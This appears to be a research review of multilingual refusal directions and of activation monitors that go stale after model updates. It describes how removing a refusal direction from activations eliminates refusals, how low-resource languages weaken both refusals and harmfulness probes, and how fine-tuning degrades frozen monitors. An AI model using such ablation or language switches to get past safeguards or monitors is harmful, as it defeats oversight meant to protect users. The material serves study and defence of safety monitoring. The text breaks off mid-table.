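To test whether languages share a refusal direction, researchers took the direction from one language and removed it from the activations while the model answered in another. Removing the English direction largely eliminated refusals in all the safety-aligned languages, in models from four families. This suggests that refusals in Thai, for example, don't depend on a separate Thai direction. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect. Adding a direction made models refuse more, though less reliably in Yoruba. Adding the English direction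 cut Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

This is good evidence that refusals in different languages depend on something shared. It doesn't show that the direction detects harmful requests equally well in each language, because the experiment only tested the direction's effect on the output.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less outside English because their activations for harmful and harmless prompts are closer together. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22. But Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though Llama complied with over 20 times as many harmful requests in Yoruba as in German. The same reversal occurred in Qwen, so the silhouette score does not predict in which languages refusals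 fail. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to how tightly its harmful prompts cluster.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia) and Tajik. The unmodified model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

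High starting rates make the raw results misleading. After Ivanova removed the Tajik direction, the model complied with 92.0% of Tajik requests, which looks like a strong effect until one notices that the rate had not changed. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the possible increase had occurred:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the share of harmful requests the model complies with. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%. This is 7.1 of a possible 8.0 percentage points, so Δ is 0.071 / 0.080 ≈ 0.89. A Δ of 1 means no refusals remained, 0 means no change, and a negative value means the model refused more than before.

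| Source of the direction | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction worked in all four languages, and the Belarusian one worked in all but Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusals in any language, including their own. That is slightly too strong for Tajik, whose direction eliminated 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. The Tajik direction seems to contain part of the shared direction, and the Bashkir one very little of it.

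The correction also makes the results for Bashkir and Tajik less precise. The model refused only 12% of Bashkir requests and 8% of Tajik ones to begin with, so each figure in the last two columns depends on a small number of refusals. Converting Ivanova's 95% confidence intervals with the same formula gives −0.08 to 0.35 for the Belarusian direction in Bashkir and −0.16 to 0.28 for the Tajik one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two effects differ.

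A direction derived from Bashkir prompts may be poor for reasons that have little to do with how the model represents Bashkir. The method of Wang and colleagues, which Ivanova followed, discards harmful prompts that the model seems unlikely to refuse. In a language where the model refuses about one request in ten, that could leave few prompts to average, making the direction noisy. The choice of layer also matters. At the layer where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The match was better in later layers for Bashkir and in earlier layers for Tajik.

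Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also reports using English activations alone to restore refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, although it identifies conditions in which this fails. So the shared direction can influence answers even in languages that do not yield a good refusal direction of their own. But Ivanova's evidence comes from one model and from machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

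### Do models detect harm but fail to act on it?

If a model answers a harmful request in Sinhala, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. The second is possible because recognising harm and refusing are partly separate inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that pushing activations along a harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

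Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models often have the information that a request is harmful but fail to use it. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl. Ten languages had more than 1%, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six had less than 0.1%: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

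| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The middle group averaged 78.9%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. GPT-4o-mini judged what counted as a refusal and agreed with human judges on 92.5% of 600 answers.

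Aziz and colleagues then derived a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer of them would reach a fixed threshold. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though it had to be added more strongly in low-resource languages.

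They used this to develop a fix. A small classifier, with a threshold set on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, labels each prompt as harmful or harmless. The system then adds the harmfulness direction for harmful prompts to encourage refusal, and removes it for harmless ones to avoid needless refusals. In the low-resource languages, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%.

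The repair needed examples from the target language to work on Llama. Without them, it shrank the gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 percentage points with no repair to 19.0.

The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged but the model still answered after the system added the direction, compared with 50% in Llama. Qwen still failed to refuse 37% of harmful requests and Llama 52%, so these cases make up about a quarter of all harmful requests to each of these two models, and a better threshold would not prevent them.

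Aziz and colleagues make a narrower claim in their abstract than in their title. They say that a complete absence of information about harmfulness can't explain many of the failures, and their results support that well. It is less certain that the information is about harmfulness in particular, because they derived their direction from almost the same contrast that Wang and colleagues used for a refusal direction.

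### A conflicting result from four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less of the English direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers had corrected their translations. Let r be the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. They calculated

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

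This is 100% if the two languages have the same r, and 0% if their r vectors are at right angles. It was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

A small retained share is compatible with a high AUROC if scores vary little within each group. A negative share is harder to reconcile with a high AUROC, because it means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. Amharic in Llama had a share of −7.4%, yet Aziz and colleagues report AUROCs well above chance in every language. The two studies used different prompts and layers, and nobody has tested which difference explains the disagreement. Oppong and colleagues also warn that models split Amharic into many small tokens, which may distort the measurement.

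Like Aziz and colleagues, they believe that models represent the harmful concepts but do not connect them to refusal. Their main evidence is that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same harmful prompts produced nearly identical vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both versions, so any difference in subject or style between the harmful and harmless prompts would make the two vectors similar, whether or not the model recognised the harm. Mistral also complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili, which is more direct evidence of understanding without refusal, but this is a single example.

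### What hard negatives add

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from PolyRefuse. These prompts are ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects, so a probe can separate them from requests for weapons or malware by recognising dangerous subjects, without representing what the user wants. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, known as hard negatives, make this shortcut less useful.

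*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used set of such prompts for finding models that refuse too readily. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe prompts that change the safe ones as little as possible, such as from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

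In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) used XSTest to repeat the test of harmfulness probes in nine languages besides English. For the easy condition, they trained a probe on English prompts from AdvBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions). For the hard condition, they trained another on the English version of XSTest. They then applied each probe to translations of the dataset it was trained on.

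| Language | Resource level | AUROC in Qwen2.5 7B, easy | AUROC in Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Drop in Qwen2.5 7B | Drop in Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Vietnamese | Middle | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
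| Arabic | Middle | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Hindi | Middle | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 | 0.216 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.173 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 | 0.365 |

In Qwen, the average drop was 0.017 for the high-resource languages, 0.042 for the middle group and 0.276 for the low-resource ones. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic, 0.496 to 0.601, includes chance.

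If scores are normally distributed with equal spread for harmful and harmless requests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.977 would catch 88% of harmful requests at a 5% false alarm rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.561 would catch about 8%.

### Are the XSTest labels right?

Balani and Panda label 200 prompts as harmful but describe them as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". Röttger and colleagues describe those 200 prompts as unsafe and the other 250 as safe prompts that resemble harmful requests. The mistake is probably only in the wording, because the numbers and labels in the experiment match XSTest, and an AUROC of 0.997 in English would be very hard to explain if both groups were safe.

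Each drop compares two probes on two tasks, so it does not show how much worse a single probe does when its negatives become harder. The easy and hard conditions use different harmful prompts, different English training data and different layers (in Qwen, layer 13 for the easy condition and layer 23 for the hard one), although Balani and Panda state that the conditions differ only in how well surface form distinguishes the prompts.

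In a cleaner test in English, Schwarz (2026, *The Entanglement Wall*) trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, then applied them unchanged to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same subject. In five models, the AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on easy data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on these pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

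So a harmfulness probe can fail on hard negatives even in English. Balani and Panda's English probe did well on them partly because it had been trained on XSTest, and Schwarz likewise found that training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models tested. There are also harder tests than XSTest, since Schwarz's original probes seldom flagged its safe prompts.

### How both findings can be true

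Suppose an activation has two numbers. One is 1 if the prompt concerns a dangerous subject, and the other is 1 if the user is asking for help with harm. A monitor adds the two numbers to get a score. In a low-resource language, the model still recognises the subject but no longer represents the request for harm:

| | Harmful request | Easy harmless request | Hard harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
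| English | (1, 1), score 2 | (0, 0), score 0 | (1, 0), score 1 |
| Low-resource language | (1, 0), score 1 | (0, 0), score 0 | (1, 0), score 1 |

With easy negatives, the AUROC is 1 in both languages. The score for harmful requests falls from 2 in English to 1 in the other language, which looks like the downward shift that Aziz and colleagues found. A threshold of 1.5 works in English but misses every harmful request in the other language. Lowering it to 0.5 catches them without flagging the easy negatives, but it also flags every hard harmless request, and no other threshold can separate these from the harmful ones.

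A readable score, a downward shift and a successful new threshold therefore do not show that the model still represents harmfulness. All three could result from the model losing the part of its representation that distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject.

However, Balani and Panda did not measure refusals, so their results do not refute the claim that models fail to act on information they have. Most of the requests that Aziz and colleagues' models failed to refuse were blatant, so recognising the subject might have been enough to prompt a refusal. English refusals sometimes depend on such cues. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts, apparently because of particular words. If that kind of cue is readable in Sinhala and the model still doesn't refuse, it is failing to use information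 it has, though that information may be closer to "dangerous subject" than to "harmful request".

### Translation and tokenisation

Balani and Panda translated their prompts with a small translation model, so the drops could partly reflect bad translations. To check, they translated the XSTest prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which scores shared character sequences from 0 to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but their drops in Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Resource level still correlated with the drop after they controlled for chrF (r = 0.70 in Qwen and 0.71 in Aya).

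This makes generally poor translation a less likely explanation, but back-translation can miss the errors that matter most for XSTest. If a translator renders "kill a Python process" with a verb used only for living things, the prompt becomes strange or threatening in the new language. Back-translation can still give "kill", so chrF would show no problem. Errors of this kind are common. In *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), word-sense problems are the largest group of linguistic difficulties for translation models. In a pilot for *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023), annotators judged 13% of translated figurative sentences incorrect in French and 40% in Hindi.

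A correct translation can cause the opposite problem by making the test easier. *One Homonym per Translation* (2019) found that unrelated meanings of the same English word nearly always take different words in another language. A good translation of the question about coke may therefore use a word that means only the drink, so the question no longer resembles a request for drugs. If good translations made the test easier in French and bad ones made it harder in Amharic, the gap between the two languages would grow even if the model represented harm equally well in both.

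These double meanings probably can't account for the whole drop. Homonyms and figures of speech make up 50 of the 250 safe prompts. Suppose that translation made all 50 indistinguishable from harmful requests, while the rest stayed at the English AUROC of 0.997. The overall AUROC would be

0.8 × 0.997 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90

which is still well above the 0.79 for Swahili and Telugu and the 0.56 for Amharic. Other translation errors could add to the effect, so a check by native speakers is still needed.

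Balani and Panda also considered tokenisation. For each word of the English original, Qwen's tokeniser uses about one token in the Mandarin translation, 5.2 in the Amharic and 8.2 in the Telugu. Languages that need more tokens tended to have larger drops. Hindi is an exception, with 5.3 tokens per English word and a drop of only 0.069.

Controlling for tokenisation as well as chrF reduced the correlation with resource level to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and it was no longer statistically significant in either model. The separate effect of tokenisation was not significant either. Resource level, translation quality and tokenisation are related, and nine languages are too few to separate their effects, so all three remain possible contributing causes.

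### Does the model understand the request?

A model may also fail to refuse because it does not understand what the user wants. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the user's goal in 99.2% of English requests, but in 10.0% to 48.4% of requests across four lower-resource languages. Harmful answers were less common in those languages (52.7%, compared with 64.3% in English). The models did not refuse more often there, but they failed more often to produce a usable answer.

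The low refusal rate that Aziz and colleagues found on harmless requests does not rule this out, since a model that understands neither harmful nor harmless requests may refuse neither. Their AUROCs show that the model detects something about the harmful prompts, but a few familiar words could be enough for that. A lower refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean more harmful help, because some answers counted as compliance may be useless.

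### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

Native speakers would write pairs of harmful and harmless requests in each language, as similar as possible in wording and subject. Writing the pairs directly, instead of translating XSTest, would ensure that each harmless request resembles a harmful one in that language. They could start from the native and culturally adapted safety prompts in *LinguaSafe* (2025), which covers 12 languages.

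The researchers would train a harmfulness probe on English pairs and keep both the probe and its layer fixed. They would test it with the same harmful requests each time, first against easy negatives and then against hard ones. They would also train a separate probe in each target language and test it on pairs that it had not seen. For every request, they would record whether the model refuses and whether it can correctly explain what the user wants. The explanations predict different results on harmful requests that the model fails to refuse:

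| Explanation | English probe separates hard pairs | Probe trained in the target language separates hard pairs | Model can explain the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents harm but does not act on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The direction for harm differs between languages | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model recognises the subject but not the harm | No | No | Yes |
| The model does not understand the request | No | No | No |

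Linear probes alone would not make the third result conclusive. The difference between Gemma and Qwen in Aziz and colleagues' repair suggests that languages and models may also fall in different rows.

To test the effect of tokenisation separately, researchers can force a tokenizer to split English words into smaller pieces than usual, which changes the number of tokens without changing the language or the translation. If the English probe then lost as much accuracy on hard pairs as it does in Telugu, tokenisation would be enough to explain the Telugu drop.

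## What happens to a monitor when the model under it is updated?

Deployed models seldom stay the same for long. Operators compress them to save memory, fine-tune them for particular customers and replace them with newer versions, often without retraining the monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how often these updates make a monitor stale, meaning less accurate because its model changed. Compression rarely reduced accuracy much, but fine-tuning did in nearly half of the tests.

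### Four monitors and twelve updates

Duan trained linear probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect whether a prompt is harmful, contains personal data, involves a high-stakes situation, or ought to be refused. The high-stakes prompts came from templates. The refusal probes used XSTest, so they separate unsafe prompts from safe ones with similar wording, and do not detect whether the model refuses.

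Each probe reads the activation at the prompt's last token in one of six layers. For every combination of model, property and layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different 85% of the training examples, and then froze them.

Five of the twelve updates quantise the model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. Three others use LoRA, which leaves a large weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it:

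W′ = W + BA

Here B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, so if W has 3,584 rows and columns, LoRA trains about 115,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. Duan trained one correction on general instructions, one on refusals and one on removing personal data from text. Three more updates merge these same corrections permanently into W. The remaining update is a safety correction trained with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model already quantised to 4 bits.

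Three of the quantised versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 test cells, each combining one model, property, update, layer and probe. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more, and a failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Every probe started at 0.75 or above, so every failure is also a large drop, but a probe that falls from 0.99 to 0.90 has a large drop without failing.

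| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning does not depend on the exact cut-off for a large drop. Duan tried cut-offs from 0.03 to 0.07, and the rate of large drops stayed below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

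The number of cells makes the evidence look broader than it is. Merging a LoRA correction leaves the model's computation almost unchanged, so the merged cells mostly repeat the LoRA ones, as Duan intended. The five probes in each group also share most of their training examples. So the fine-tuning results rest on a few trained corrections in each of two models.

This matters most for QLoRA, which looks worse than LoRA. The QLoRA correction was for safety only, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training data. When Duan retrained the safety correction from different random starts, the median change varied by up to 0.024, more than the 0.020 gap between LoRA and QLoRA. The results don't settle whether fine-tuning a quantised model is riskier than fine-tuning an ordinary one.

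### Which monitors go stale?

The four properties differed at least as much as the updates did:

| Probe | Median AUROC before the update | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

The table understates the effect of fine-tuning because a third of the cells behind these percentages are quantised models, and quantisation caused only 16 large drops in total. Even if all 16 were in personal-data probes, 82% of the fine-tuned personal-data cells had a large drop. For refusal probes, the share is at most 12%.

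The failure rates partly depend on each probe's starting score. A personal-data probe that starts at 0.85 fails after losing 0.15, but a refusal probe that starts at 0.99 has to lose almost twice as much. Duan also suggests that personal data is a fine detail of the text, which the model may represent along low-variance directions that fine-tuning can easily displace. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model to rewrite this kind of text. But training a behaviour does not necessarily degrade its monitor, since the safety corrections left the refusal probes comparatively stable.

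A monitor can perform much worse at the settings operators use even when its AUROC falls only slightly. The harmfulness probes' AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

### Has the information gone, or has it moved?

Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. If a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe with that recovery would reach 0.948. So the updated models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but along a different direction from the one the old probes used.

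A small example shows how a probe can fail while the information survives. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two coordinates and treats a higher value as more harmful. Fine-tuning then turns all activations clockwise by 60 degrees:

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Probe's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 and 0 |
| After the turn | (1, −1.73) | (1.73, 1) | 1 and 1.73 |
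| After turning back | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 and 0 |

The rotation reverses the order of the two prompts, so the probe now mislabels both. The points are still 2.83 apart, and a new probe could separate them as well as the old one did. Rotating the activations back by 60 degrees makes the old probe work again.

Duan's repair does something similar without needing to know the angle or any labels. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation into the matching old one. Duan does not specify the fitting method, but a standard choice is to minimise

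Σ ‖A x_new − x_old‖²

In the example, two prompts are enough to find the matrix A that maps new activations to old ones. If the prompts' old activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), their new ones are (0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, 0.5), and the only matrix that maps the new pair to the old pair is a 60-degree counterclockwise rotation. This works whether or not either prompt is harmful. The frozen probe is then applied to A x_new instead of x_new.

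Duan tried this on a targeted set of 216 cells, using prompts for the fitting that were separate from the test prompts. Of these cells, 105 had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and the method repaired all of the other 111:

| Probe | Cells repaired, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 51 |
| Harmful requests | 27 |
| High stakes | 24 |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 9 |

A repair counted as successful if it regained half of the lost AUROC or lifted the probe above 0.70. This definition was generous, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would have counted as repaired at 0.71. Typical repairs brought probes back to about their original AUROC. The personal-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

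Two controls show that the repair depended on matching old and new activations. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts both made the probes considerably worse. The repair is also further evidence that the information had moved, because a map fitted without labels could not have learned the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. However, the operator needs the old model or its stored activations, and a separate map for every update and layer.

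### Large turns that do little harm

The size of a turn is a poor guide to how much it harms the probe. In the example, turning the activations by 60 degrees the other way would have moved the harmful prompt to (1, 1.73) and the harmless one to (−1.73, 1). The gap between their scores would then have grown from 2 to 2.73, and the old probe would have worked better than before.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured such turns in released models. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's chat version. The other was distilled, meaning that DeepSeek had trained it on reasoning written by its larger R1 model.

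The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on types of XSTest prompt left out of training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another benchmark. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the size of the rotation and the change in AUROC. Under distillation, the rotation was not specific to harmfulness, since directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

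If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equal round clouds, then under the cosine rule for a moved direction, the old probe would keep 87% of the separation after a turn of 30 degrees. That would lower an AUROC of 0.92 only to 0.89. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the 82% to 86% that the rule predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was in directions that the probe does not use.

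These results seem more reassuring than Duan's, but they mostly concern the property that held up best there. The false-positive rates are less reassuring. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones.

### The same AUROC at a different false-alarm rate

Duan's criteria rely on AUROC, so they cannot detect an update that moves all scores up or down together. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts on public models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 18 tests, they kept the probe and threshold fixed and replaced the model with a later release or training stage.

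By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes went stale, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.006. But the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another. The two most extreme cases both involve Mistral 7B:

| Update | AUROC before and after | Change at the frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 0.917 and 0.911 | False alarms rose from 1.0% to 15.1% |
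| Chat model v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 and 0.973 | Harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5% |

A modest change in the scores can have this effect because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-alarm rate at threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives a rate of 1%. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the rate becomes 1 − Φ(1.53), or 6.3%. Shire and Kim found that shifts in the mean and spread accounted for most of the change. A model that used only these two numbers came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 tests in the second half of the study. A model that used only the mean did so in 73%.

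Eight of the ten rises were in the first half of the study, which mostly replaced base models with chat models and prompted the chat models without their usual template. The second half used the templates and compared later versions or training stages of chat models, with one exception. The design therefore can't show whether the kind of update or the prompt format made the difference. The format also changed in three second-half tests, including both where false alarms doubled.

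Mapping the updated model's activations back to the old model's did not reliably correct the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 updates, including nine LoRA runs of their own. The false-alarm rate stayed off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates when they used least squares with a penalty on large weights, and in 13 when they restricted the map to rotations and reflections. Recalculating the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts worked better in the nine tests where they tried it, bringing the rate to within 2% of its target.

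The new threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't improve detection. The probe caught 40% of harmful prompts in the Mistral base model. In the chat model, it caught 79% with the old threshold but also flagged 15% of harmless prompts. With the new threshold, false alarms fell back to 1% and the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts.

### Describing activations by their neighbours

Another approach is meant to make repair unnecessary. In the worked example, the turn changes every coordinate but not the angle between any two prompts, so it would not affect a probe that used those angles.

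Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, build their probes this way. They choose a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and describe each new activation x by its angles to the activations a₁ to aₖ of the anchors:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

The cosine of each angle is the cosine similarity of the two activations.

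Their main version first joins the activations from many layers into one long vector. The method's final output always has k numbers, whatever the size of the model, so a probe trained on one model can run on a completely different one. Across several groups of tasks, transferred probes kept on average 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model. But transfer can also fail. A transferred probe for whether a mathematical solution will turn out correct had an AUROC of 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787.

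Bakker and Louizos also tested the probes for staleness on XSTest. They trained them on two Qwen2.5 chat models, then either quantised the models or fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests, with LoRA or QLoRA and 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the range of average changes in hundredths of AUROC:

| Model and update | Standard probe | Angles, six layers joined | Angles, one layer at a time |
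|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, quantised | −3.6 to −2.3 | −0.3 | −2.6 to −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, refusal training | −9.8 to −8.0 | −4.2 to −3.3 | −7.4 to −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, quantised | −0.3 to −0.2 | −0.1 to +0.1 | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal training | −8.1 to −4.8 | −1.2 to −0.1 | −13.0 to −6.5 |

The angle-based probes that joined six layers lost far less than standard probes. The angles are probably not the main reason, because single-layer angle-based probes did worse than standard ones after refusal training in the 7B model. Joining the layers may matter more, but the test did not include a standard probe that reads all six layers together.

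A simple rotation of the activations also doesn't explain the results. These probes measured angles between the updated model's activations and the anchors' old ones, so a rotation shared by all prompts would cancel out only if the anchors' activations were recomputed with the updated model. When Bakker and Louizos did this, the joined-layer probes did not improve overall, and in the 3B model trained on 512 examples they lost more performance than before. Refusal training must have changed how the prompts were arranged relative to one another, which a rotation cannot do.

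### Why do two tests on XSTest disagree?

The standard probes in that table lost 8 to 10 points in Qwen2.5 3B. Duan's refusal probes, which used the same prompts and the same six layers, had a median loss of 0.1 to 1 point in the repair experiment.

The choice of model explains some of this. Duan did not test the 3B model, which seems more fragile, since its probes lost 2 to 4 points even from quantisation. (Bakker and Louizos say Duan used both of their models, but Duan used Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B.) The choice of model can't explain all of it, because the standard probes also lost 5 to 8 points in the 7B model, which both studies tested.

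Another difference is that Bakker and Louizos report means over layers and runs, while Duan reports medians, which a few very bad layers barely change. If five layers lose 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 points and a sixth loses 26, the median loss is 1 point and the mean is 5. Duan found that the damage was concentrated in particular combinations of property and layer. But at most 12% of the refusal probes had a large drop after fine-tuning, so the use of medians probably accounts for only part of the gap.

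The remaining possible explanation is the fine-tuning itself. Both studies trained models to refuse, but on different examples, and one set may have moved the activations further. The amount of training doesn't reliably predict the damage. With LoRA, 256 examples did more damage than 512 in both Qwen models. In LoRA runs on Mistral 7B, Shire and Kim found the largest errors in false-alarm rates after 25 steps, not after 100 or 400. The kind of training mattered more in their runs, where two safety datasets disturbed false-alarm rates five to seven times as much as general instructions did.

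Shire and Kim compared their small AUROC losses with those in both earlier studies but could not explain the differences, because the model, data, task and amount of training all varied. If each team ran its probes on the other's fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and reported every layer separately, the results would show whether the differences come from the probes, the fine-tuning or the averaging.

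### Quantisation and SAE features

Probes mostly still work after quantisation, but individual SAE features are less robust. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same tokens through original and quantised versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using one frozen SAE for each model.

The quantised versions used simple rounding. For each group of weights, the method divides the range into equal steps and rounds every weight w to the nearest one:

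ŵ = s × round(w / s), with s = (largest weight) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits, and "largest" means largest in absolute value. If the largest weight is 1.27, then 8 bits give steps of 0.01, and a weight of 0.25 stays at 0.25. With 4 bits the steps are 0.18, and the same weight is rounded to 0.18.

Duan then calculated the correlation between each feature's values in the two versions. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

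| Bits per weight | Survived, Pythia-70M | Survived, Gemma 2 2B | Damaged, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 0% |
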